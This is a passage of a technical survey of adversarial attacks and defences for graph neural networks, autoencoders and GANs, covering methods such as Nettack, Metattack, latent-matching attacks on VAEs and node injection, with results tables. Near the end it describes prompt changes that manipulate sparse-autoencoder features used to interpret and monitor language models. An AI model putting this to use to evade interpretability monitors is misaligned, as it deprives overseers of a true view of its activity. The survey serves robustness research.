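Changing one edge alters only a few entries of Â², so Nettack can quickly calculate the exact effect on the surrogate. A gradient is less reliable, as it is with word swaps, and Zügner and colleagues found that it sometimes had the wrong sign.

Nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, so Nettack uses constraints meant to keep its changes unnoticeable. The first preserves the distribution of links. In many real networks the share of nodes with x links falls roughly as x^−α, so Nettack fits this curve to the original and the altered graph and rejects any change that makes the two fits differ detectably. The test is strict enough to reject 95% of pairs drawn from the same distribution. The second constraint lets Nettack give a node a new feature only if that feature already occurs often enough elsewhere together with the ones the node has. In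 a network of scientific papers whose features are words, the unconstrained attack added "david" to papers on neural networks, while the constrained one chose words such as "bayesian" and "inference".

The test graphs were Cora-ML and Citeseer, two citation networks whose classes are paper topics, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. The budget was the target's number of links plus two. The table gives the percentage of target nodes that a graph convolutional network still classified correctly after retraining.

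| Graph | No attack | Random edges to other classes | FGSM | Nettack, direct | Nettack, five influencers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90 | 61 | 3 | 1 | 67 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 60 | 7 | 2 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | 93 | 36 | 41 | 6 | 86 |

Random edges alone did a lot of damage, which suggests that the budget is generous. It lets an attacker give a node more fake neighbours than real ones. A simple gradient attack came close to Nettack on the two citation networks, and Nettack was clearly better only on PolBlogs. Well-connected nodes were slightly harder to fool, even though the budget grew with the number of links. Of the nodes with 100 links or more, 5% were still classified correctly, compared with 0.3% of those with up to five.

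The altered graphs also worked against DeepWalk, which represents nodes using random walks and has neither convolutions nor node features. Its accuracy on the Cora-ML targets fell from 82% to 2%. Nettack remains a standard attack to test against, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes it.

### An attacker that learns from labels

In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), the attacker needs only the labels that the target network predicts. The attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning and treats the changes as moves in a game:

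1. The state of the game is the graph as altered so far, together with the target node.
2. Each move adds or deletes one edge. The attacker picks one end of the edge first, then the other.
3. After a fixed number of moves the game ends. The reward is 1 if the network misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not.
4. A second graph neural network learns to predict the final reward for every possible choice, and the attacker takes the choice with the highest prediction.

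Picking the two ends of an edge separately keeps the search manageable. The Cora graph used here has 2,708 nodes, which form about 7.3 million ordered pairs, but the attacker scores at most 2,708 nodes for each end, or 5,416 per move.

For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge, within two steps of the target node, warning that more deletions might change the node's true label. The table gives the target network's accuracy in per cent. The finance graph links the buyers, sellers and credit cards in one day's transactions on an online marketplace.

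| Graph | Nodes | No attack | RL-S2V | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 81.0 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 79.9 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Finance | 2,382,980 | 88.7 | 85.4 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V found nearly all the harmful deletions. It also worked on new nodes without further queries, though less well. On Cora, it cut accuracy on these nodes from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best possible deletions would have cut it to 70.8%.

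In a second experiment, the network had to classify graphs by whether they have one, two or three separate parts. A simple program can check the answer, so the attacker could be limited to changes that preserve it. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a network with five rounds of message passing from 97.9% to 49.5%, while a gradient attack lowered it only to 75.5%. Dai and colleagues suspect that the final pooling step, which combines all the nodes, spreads the gradient so evenly that the important edges no longer stand out.

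### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

An image classifier is normally tested on pictures that were not available during training. A citation network, however, is usually a single graph, and the classifier trains on all of it except the labels of the nodes it must later classify. In this setting, called transductive learning, an attacker who adds an edge to a test node also changes the training data, so an evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack once the operator retrains the classifier. The two kinds of attack remain distinct in inductive learning, where new nodes arrive after training.

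Nettack chooses its changes as if the weights were fixed and relies on them still working after retraining. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, made retraining part of the objective. Their attack, now usually called Metattack, tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. For an altered graph A′, it solves

maximise L_attack(A′, θ*) subject to θ* = the weights θ that minimise L_train(A′, θ)

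The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer one is the attacker's. To connect them, Metattack writes out training as a chain of T steps, much as one unrolls a recurrent network, and differentiates through the whole chain:

dL/dA′ = ∂L/∂A′ + ∂L/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA′

The first term is an edge's direct effect on the predictions. The second is its effect by way of the trained weights. The sum is called a meta-gradient, and the attack uses it as follows:

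1. Train a surrogate on the labelled nodes, and use its predictions as stand-in labels for the rest.
2. Train the surrogate again from random weights for 100 steps, on the graph as altered so far.
3. Compute the meta-gradient of the loss on the stand-in labels for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for pairs that already share an edge, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
5. Flip the pair with the highest value that meets Nettack's limits on the link distribution, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

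With a budget of 5% of the edges, a graph convolutional network trained on the altered graph misclassified the following percentages of the unlabelled nodes:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random changes guided by the true labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Direct term only | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

Most of the harm thus comes from the effect on the weights. Zügner and Günnemann confirmed this in another test, where they altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A network trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one, but a network trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate on the clean one. A graph altered to disrupt training may therefore be almost harmless at test time, even though the two kinds of attack change the same data.

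On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made the network less accurate than a classifier that ignores the graph. About 80% of Metattack's changes added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. That pattern alone does not explain the damage, since the random attack in the table also adds edges only between classes and had access to all the true labels. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack networks that predict missing edges.

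### Edges as probabilities

Metattack chooses edges one at a time and never revises earlier choices. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a relaxation instead. It gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair, and runs PGD on all these numbers together. When a step pushes their sum over the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from every number and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of one edge and the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it subtracts about 0.27 from each and leaves 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. At the end, the attack draws 20 random sets of edges with these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget.

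By changing 5% of the edges while the network's weights stayed fixed, the attack raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack. On Citeseer, the error rate rose from 28.9% to as much as 37.1%. Adversarial training against the attack reduced the Cora error rate to 22.0%. These error rates are not comparable with Metattack's because the network was not retrained on the altered graph.

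The relaxation needs a number for every pair of nodes, which becomes impossible for large graphs. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues put the memory needed for PubMed, with fewer than 20,000 nodes, at around 20 GB. For a graph of 111 million papers they estimated roughly an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Their own method, PR-BCD, works on a small random block of pairs at a time:

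1. Draw a random block of node pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, update the probabilities and project them back into the budget.
3. Keep the promising pairs, and replace those whose probability is zero with new random ones.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining probabilities.
5. Draw the final edges at random, as Xu and colleagues did.

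A simpler variant, GR-BCD, immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. Both variants miss most pairs in a very large graph, but an attacker can succeed without the best edges by finding enough harmful ones. On Cora-ML, the block method was as strong as the full relaxation.

Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss. An attack on a whole graph shares one budget among thousands of nodes, and the usual cross-entropy loss has its largest gradients at nodes that the network already gets wrong. The gradient with respect to the right class's logit has magnitude 0.9 when the network gives that class a probability of 0.1, but only 0.4 when the probability is 0.6. The attack can thus raise the loss without causing any new errors. They instead used tanh(z_wrong − z_right), where z_wrong is the highest logit among the wrong classes and z_right is the logit of the right class.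 Its slope is 1 at the decision boundary and about 0.07 when the logits are 2 apart, so the budget goes to nodes that are close to changing their label.

On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a perceptron that doesn't use edges. On the graph of 111 million papers, attacks on single nodes succeeded about 90% of the time with a budget equal to a quarter of the node's links. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combined the block method with meta-gradients to extend poisoning to larger graphs too.

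### Defences that failed

Many defences for graph networks rely on a trait of the edges that earlier attacks added. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with few features in common. SVD-GCN replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its main patterns and so removes most of the effect of Nettack's edges. Other defences learn to give suspicious neighbours less weight.

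Mujkanovic and colleagues categorised 49 published defences and attacked seven of the most popular, selected before they ran any experiments. Nearly all of the original evaluations had used attacks computed on an undefended network. Mujkanovic's team instead designed adaptive attacks for each defence, with full knowledge of how it worked. Against Jaccard-GCN, an attacker can add edges that its filter lets through, and the team developed a first working attack in about half an hour. SVD-GCN took three days because its simplification step gives very unstable gradients. The team replaced that step with a weight for each new edge that estimates how much of the edge would survive. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges then reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

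They summarised robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, which avoids picking one convenient budget. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average. When the attack covered the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary graph convolutional network with well-chosen settings. Two kept part of their advantage in some cases: GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Geisler and colleagues' own defence, which replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median. A few extreme values have little effect on a median. In the example with two neighbours, the median of 1, 1, −0.5 and −2.5 is 0.25, so the added edge would not flip the label.

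The tests mostly used two small citation networks, and the defences ranked differently on each, so the results are little help in predicting which defence would work best on a payment network. They do show that withstanding attacks designed for other models is weak evidence of a defence's robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but SVD-GCN would have passed part of this test if the set had not included graphs designed to attack it.

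A certificate proves that no change within the attacker's budget can alter a prediction, which gives a lower limit on robustness, whereas attacks give an upper limit. One approach classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and derives the guarantee from how consistently they receive the same label. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues doubted that even a version designed for sparse graphs would be fast enough for very large ones, because the network has to run so many times.

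### Whether the true class survives the attack

All these results assume that changing a few edges leaves a node's true class unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that this assumption often fails for common budgets. Most nodes in real graphs have only a few links, so a budget of a few edges can replace all the information the graph contains about a node.

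Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to share an edge as two nodes of different classes. The features of the two classes overlapped, and K, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, set how informative the features were. Because the researchers knew the rules that generated the graphs, they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after any change. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker linked them to nodes of the other class.

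| Edges added | Weak features (K = 1) | Stronger features (K = 3) | Features almost sufficient (K = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| The node's number of links | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's number of links plus two | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row is Nettack's budget. With weak features, an ideal classifier would change its answer for almost every node, so a network that does the same has made no mistake. Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust if it keeps its old answer when the ideal classifier would change. At K = 0.5, with the attacker limited to as many changes as the node had links, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness under a weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the 30.3%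 to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

The same graphs also contained genuine adversarial examples. Under strong attacks, the usual measure ranked the networks in the same order as the corrected one, but under weak attacks the order could differ. The evidence for over-robustness on real graphs is indirect, because nobody knows the rules that generated those graphs. On Cora-ML, the median prediction for a node with a single edge withstood more than ten added or removed edges under the weak attack, which suggests over-robustness.

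How much the objection matters depends on what determines the label. If a paper's topic is inferred partly from its citations, enough new citations can make another topic the better answer. But a thief's account is still fraudulent after the thief links it to honest customers. Even an ideal classifier might be fooled by those links, in which case the mistake isn't a flaw in the network, but the bank still misses the fraud. Gosch and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more to claims about how good a network is than to claims about what an attacker can achieve.

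### Forged accounts and written text

An outside attacker often can't edit links between existing accounts but can open new accounts. Sun and colleagues made this argument in 2020 when they extended RL-S2V to node injection, according to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024). The attack budget then limits both the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses such a budget for an attacker who knows the true labels of only a small set of nodes and trains a surrogate model on them.

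The attacker can choose an injected node's features freely, but a node that resembles none of its neighbours is easy to spot. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a reinforcement-learning agent to inject nodes that match the original graph in their own features and in the larger patterns of links. It reports attacks that do more damage and are harder to detect than those of earlier methods.

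Two recent attacks differ in what the attacker needs. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) queries the target's prediction scores to learn which features and extra edges to create. *PEANUT* (2026) can start at once because it needs no surrogate, training or repeated optimisation, but it requires the network's vector representation of each node, which a commercial service might not reveal. It did the most damage to networks that depend heavily on nearby nodes, especially those that use the table of edges without rescaling it.

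Graph transformers depend less on immediate neighbours, since their attention can connect any two nodes. They still need information about the graph's structure, which they often receive as position codes, such as the number of steps between two nodes. These codes can change abruptly when an edge changes, so an attacker has to smooth them before using gradients. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, designed the first adaptive attacks on these models, including node injection, and found that the models were also vulnerable. Adversarial training with the same attacks made the models substantially more robust.

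In many graphs, the nodes carry text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's posts, and an attacker can change both the words and the links. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) introduces BadGraph, an attack that changes both. On one dataset, with word counts as features, changing only the text lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 85.5% to 84.2%, and changing only the edges lowered it to 78.7%. Changing both lowered it to 71.3%, a larger drop than the other two combined. GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, fell from 85.0% to 54.7% under the combined attack. BadGraph also worked against two large language models that received the graph and its texts as a written prompt, so replacing message passing with a language model does not remove the weakness.

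## Autoencoders, attacked through the latent code

An autoencoder returns a reconstruction of its input, so an attacker has no label to flip. The encoder maps an input x to a latent code z = enc(x), and the decoder maps z to a reconstruction dec(z). Training lowers the average reconstruction loss over many inputs, for example ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖². If the code for a 784-pixel image of a digit has only 20 numbers, the network must keep what distinguishes one digit from another and drop most of the rest.

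In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σ · η, where η is standard normal noise. The training loss is

reconstruction loss + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q(z|x) is the normal distribution that the encoder assigns to x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and in the loss it pulls every code towards a standard normal distribution. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

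An attacker may want the decoder to produce a chosen image, to garble its output, or to mislead a program that uses the code, such as a classifier. The usual way to get a chosen image is to match its code:

minimise Δ(enc(x + δ), enc(x_t)) + λ‖δ‖, with every pixel of x + δ valid

x_t is the target image, Δ a distance between codes, and λ the price of distortion. The decoder receives nothing but the code. If the two codes are equal, the output is the target's reconstruction, whatever x + δ looks like.

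For an ordinary autoencoder, Δ can be the Euclidean distance. A VAE's codes are distributions, so the attacker uses the KL divergence between them:

KL = ½ Σ [ (μₐ − μₜ)²/σₜ² + σₐ²/σₜ² − ln(σₐ²/σₜ²) − 1 ]

The sum runs over the entries of the code, where a marks the altered image and t the target. If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the means are 0.5 apart, one entry contributes 12.5. If both standard deviations are 0.5 instead, the entry contributes only 0.5, because the two distributions overlap more.

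To garble the output, the attacker instead maximises the distance between the reconstructions of x + δ and x while keeping the size of δ under a fixed limit. This is PGD with a different loss.

### Harder to fool than classifiers

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Tabacof, Tavares and Valle tried latent matching on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each of 25 pairs of original and target images, they ran the attack with 100 values of λ. Attacking the output directly had only blurred the reconstructions. Matching the latent code could produce the target, but it required larger changes than the faint ones that fool classifiers. With hand-tuned λ, some altered images still resembled the original while their reconstructions approached the target.

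The output's similarity to the target rose in proportion to the distortion, then levelled off once the latent codes matched. The researchers had hoped for a sudden jump, where a little more distortion would switch the output to the target. SVHN was much easier to attack than MNIST, and VAEs resisted slightly better than ordinary autoencoders.

Classifiers attacked in the same way showed a sudden jump in the probability of the wrong class, but when Tabacof and colleagues plotted logits, the line was again nearly straight. Suppose an attack steadily lowers the right class's logit lead from 4 to −4. The attack fully succeeds just past the halfway point, when the label becomes wrong, but an autoencoder moved halfway towards its target still produces a poor picture of it. Autoencoders therefore resist attack partly because the attacker's goal is stricter.

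### Three attacks and a picture of a kitten

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker could profit from such an attack. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other only latent codes. An attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, the sender encodes and transmits it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker's account.

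They compared three attacks, mainly on the VAE-GAN, a VAE whose training adds a discriminator to make the reconstructions sharper:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the codes and then fools it with an ordinary targeted attack.
- The full-loss attack uses the VAE's own loss, with the target's reconstruction in place of the original image.
- The latent attack minimises the Euclidean distance between the codes.

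They scored the results automatically by encoding each reconstruction again and classifying its code. The MNIST and SVHN columns show attacks targeting the digit 0. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Attack | MNIST: classified as 0 | SVHN: convincing zeros | CelebA | Time for 1,000 MNIST examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 29–90%, depending on the original digit | No effective setting found | Not tested | 277 s |
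| Full loss | 97–100% | About 5 of 100 | Best match to the target | 734 s |
| Latent | 100% | About 85 of 100 | Good match | 236 s |

The classifier attack fooled its own classifier almost every time, but when the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4. So it is easier to mislead a program that uses the latent code than to control the reconstruction. The full-loss attack is slow because it must run the decoder at every step.

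The choice of target also matters. When Kos and colleagues used the code of one randomly chosen 8 as the MNIST target, the latent attack never succeeded. When they used the average code of all the 8s, it succeeded on 12% to 100% of images, depending on the original digit. The perturbations were large. On MNIST, the latent attack changed pixels by 0.105 (root mean square), whereas changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of Szegedy and colleagues' perceptrons to zero.

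An attacker with access to the latent code can change it directly instead of disguising an image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) perturbs the code within a small Euclidean distance to make the decoder's output collapse, for instance into an all-black picture. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) places the attacker between the sender and the receiver, able to freely read and rewrite the transmitted codes. The receiver's unmodified decoder then produces an image with the attacker's chosen content. Authenticating the transmission would stop this attack but not the earlier one with the kitten image, because there the sender itself transmits the malicious code.

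### Scoring distortion at both ends

An attack on an autoencoder can always get closer to its target by distorting the input more, so a success rate needs an arbitrary cut-off. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, avoided one by measuring the whole trade-off:

1. Run the attack with 51 values of λ.
2. For each result, plot the distortion of the input against the distance between the output and the target image.
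3. Rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is the full distance between the original and the target, and an output distance of 0 is the best reconstruction of the target that the model can manage.
4. Compute the area under the curve. A larger area means a more resistant model.

If the curve falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a distortion of 0.5, the area is 0.25. The table gives averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, multiplied by 100. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds its picture in steps, here 16, and can use attention to work on one patch at a time.

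| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credit both recurrence and attention with making DRAW more resistant, but only the version with attention is clearly more resistant when the attacker picks whichever attack works better. DRAW without attention then scores 26, about the same as the simplest VAE. Testing with the latent attack alone would have made both versions look far safer than they are.

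Even the weaker models were not easy targets. No attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

### Smoother codes

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) traced the weakness to encoders that add too little noise to the latent code. Such a VAE can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. With more noise, the codes of different images overlap, so training makes the decoder produce similar reconstructions from neighbouring codes.

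Raising β adds noise but blurs the reconstructions. Willetts and colleagues preferred the β-TCVAE, which penalises only the statistical dependence between entries of the code. They also built the Seatbelt-VAE, which applies this penalty to a VAE with several layers of codes. Its decoder uses all the layers, so an attacker can't succeed by controlling only the lowest one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a classifier that works on the codes, before and after a latent attack.

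| Dataset | Ordinary VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 72 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 78 → 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57 → 16 | 49 → 26 | 48 → 39 |

These gains did not all carry over to other datasets. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, found no consistent advantage for a β-TCVAE with a single layer of codes. Using several layers does not by itself protect a VAE either. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) cites earlier evidence that simple attacks easily fool the top layers of deep hierarchical VAEs. The paper's own model, which gives the top layer a compressed version of the image, resisted attacks better than a standard one.

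Smooth encoders are trained adversarially. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes the method as searching for the small perturbation that changes each image's code most, then teaching the encoder to give both versions similar codes. The protection can drop sharply once an attack exceeds the budget used in training. In results that Kuzina and colleagues quote for coloured digits, one smooth encoder kept 89% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.1 but only 2% at 0.2, where a version trained for 0.2 kept 87%. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the published results, because the models' reconstruction errors were several times those of their own VAE.

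### What the encoder's noise contributes

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, worked out how much perturbation a VAE tolerates. Any change to the input alters the reconstruction a little, so they chose a radius r and asked when the output is more likely than not to stay within r of the normal reconstruction. To a first approximation, this holds for every perturbation with an L2 length below

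R = σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and J contains the derivatives of the code's means with respect to the pixels. p is the probability that the output stays within r without any attack, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations. With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.84 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, R is about 0.2.

Doubling the noise doubles R as long as p stays the same. Too much noise ruins the reconstructions even without an attack, so p drops below one half and the guarantee disappears. In experiments, raising β increased the noise and reduced ‖J‖, and attacks did less damage.

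Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, turned this approach into a guarantee that one can set before training. They limit the Lipschitz constants of the networks, which cap how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the decoder's constant is a, the encoder's is b and the noise is fixed at σ, the reconstruction stays within r with probability of at least p for all perturbations up to

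√( (1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

With a = b = 1, r = 4, p = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 1, the limit is 2. Without noise it would be 2.83, so noise weakens the guarantee here, whereas Camuto and colleagues found the opposite. Barrett and colleagues also found in experiments that the noise mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants.

The two results are compatible if noise helps mainly by making the networks smoother during training. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) supports this reading, since it found that a noisier encoder acts as a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant. Once that constant is fixed separately, the noise only adds random error. Barrett and colleagues' limit is a certificate, so no later attack can break it.

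### Correcting the code after the attack

Kuzina and colleagues left the trained model alone and repaired the code at test time. An altered image still looks like the original, so a code that reconstructs it well should lie close to the original's code. Their defence uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search guided by gradients:

1. Encode the image to get a starting code.
2. Move the code with some random momentum towards values that are both typical for the model and decode to something like the image.
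3. Accept or reject the move by a rule that favours more probable codes.
4. Repeat, for up to 1,000 steps in their tests, and decode the result.

Under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the reconstructions of MNIST digits had a similarity of only 0.36 to the normal ones, where 1 means identical. The correction raised this to 0.76. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, it raised similarity only from 0.47 to 0.54.

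The correction was much less useful for classifiers that work on the code than for compression. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.1 from 8% to 25% but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 90% to 76%. On coloured digits, it lowered accuracy without an attack from 100% to 42%.

When Kuzina and colleagues included the correction in the attacker's calculation, attacks became much harder. They used only PGD and acknowledged that more sophisticated adaptive attacks might do better.

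### When the attack stalls

That caution applies to most of these results. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that previous attacks often stopped early because their gradients had vanished. A layer that shrinks signals in some directions almost to nothing also shrinks the gradients that pass back through it. This unintentional gradient masking makes the model look robust even though damaging perturbations exist.

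Their attack, GRILL, measures the distance between the clean and the attacked signal after every layer k, written Dₖ, as well as at the output, D_out. It maximises the product

D_out · Σₖ Dₖ

whose gradient is D_out · Σₖ ∇Dₖ + (Σₖ Dₖ) · ∇D_out. If ∇D_out vanishes, the gradients from earlier layers still move the input, and D_out scales them. A plain sum of distances would lose the influence of the output in that case.

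Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues report significantly stronger attacks on five kinds of autoencoder, including in adaptive settings, such as against the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo defence. Older robustness scores are therefore best read as upper bounds. This includes the scores in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024), which trains a VAE to give an image and its noisy copy similar codes and reports better resistance with no loss of reconstruction quality.

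### Anomaly detectors and fake-image detectors

An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to reconstruct unusual inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error can be used to flag them. To avoid detection, an attacker chooses a perturbation δ that minimises this error, ‖x + δ − dec(enc(x + δ))‖, while keeping whatever makes the input x harmful.

A linear autoencoder's error is the distance from the input to the flat surface it has learned, so an attacker who wants to cut the error from 5 to an alarm threshold of 3 must change the input by at least 2 in L2 norm. A deep autoencoder doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because it may also reconstruct some abnormal inputs well, and an attacker can use the gradient to find them. In 2020 Goodge and colleagues studied this attack on sensor data from an industrial testbed, where the anomalies were physical attacks on the plant. One of their two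 defences adjusted the latent code at test time to improve the reconstruction, much as Kuzina and colleagues did later.

Some detectors of AI-generated pictures instead treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that a picture is artificial. Many image generators create pictures by decoding a latent code, and the same autoencoder usually reconstructs these pictures better than it does real photographs. The attacker therefore has to raise the error, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two ways to do so within an L∞ budget. The first pushes the picture's code as far as possible from its original value, expecting the decoder to handle such an unusual code badly. The second directly maximises the difference between the altered picture and its reconstruction, as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure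 of visual similarity. Both need gradients from the autoencoder, which the attacker can compute when its weights are public.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion edit a photograph by encoding it, changing the code and decoding the result. PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people protect a photograph from such editing by perturbing it first. One of its attacks uses the latent matching of 2016 to match the photograph's code to that of another image, such as a plain grey one. An editing model then works from the wrong code and gives an unrealistic result.

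The owner of a photograph has to choose a protective perturbation before publishing it, but an editor can later switch to an encoder that the perturbation doesn't affect. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) uses adversarial training to make a diffusion model's VAE give perturbed images stable codes while keeping the codes of ordinary images much the same. The stated aim is better generation and robustness, but making the encoder less sensitive to small perturbations also weakens protective ones. Also in 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detects and removes protective perturbations in artists' images.

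### Features that shift inside language models

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers interpret a language model. Its input is the list of numbers the model computes internally for a token, and its code is longer, often many times longer. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps all but a few of the code's entries at zero. Researchers give each entry, or feature, a label such as "legal language", based on the texts that activate it.

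The attacker tries to change which features are active while changing little else. Thresholds make this easier, because if a feature switches on at 1.0 and its input is 0.98, a shift of 0.02 activates it. In 2025, Li and colleagues searched for small changes to the prompt that would alter the active features. These changes could manipulate the interpretation in most of the scenarios they tested. The language model's own activations stayed almost the same, so the fault lay mainly in the sparse autoencoder rather than the model it was meant to explain. The researchers concluded that without further processing, such features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model, since someone could have a reason to hide what it is doing.

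## Generative adversarial networks as targets and as tools

Like the decoder of an autoencoder, the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short code z into a picture G(z), but it learns to do this without an encoder, from random codes that usually follow a normal distribution. The discriminator receives these pictures and real ones, x, and outputs the probability D that a picture is real. Goodfellow and colleagues published the objective in 2014:

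min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this value and the generator's weights to lower it. If D is 0.9 on real pictures and 0.2 on generated ones, the value is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance, D is 0.5 everywhere and the value falls to 2 · ln 0.5 = −1.39. This is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and it reaches it only when its pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones. Training is often unstable, so many systems use the Wasserstein version, which replaces the probability with an unbounded score and drops the logarithms.

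The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, and a picture that fools the discriminator is a training success rather than an attack. Adversarial training of a classifier is also a min-max problem, but the opponent is a simulated attacker that can change each input only within a set limit. Attacks involving GANs occur when someone tampers with a generator, extracts information from it, or uses it against another network.

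### Codes that lead outside the training data

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, showed that a user who can choose a generator's input code can make it produce images very different from those it was trained on, such as pictures of other things from a generator trained on faces. They imagine an attacker submitting such codes to a web service that displays the results, making it show offensive images. The attack needs the generator's weights, which an attacker could plausibly have because such services often run the model on the user's own computer or use a public one.

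The service might check that a code looks like a random draw before running the generator. The attacker therefore minimises

d(x_t, G(z)) + Σᵢ ωᵢ (mᵢ(z) − μᵢ)²

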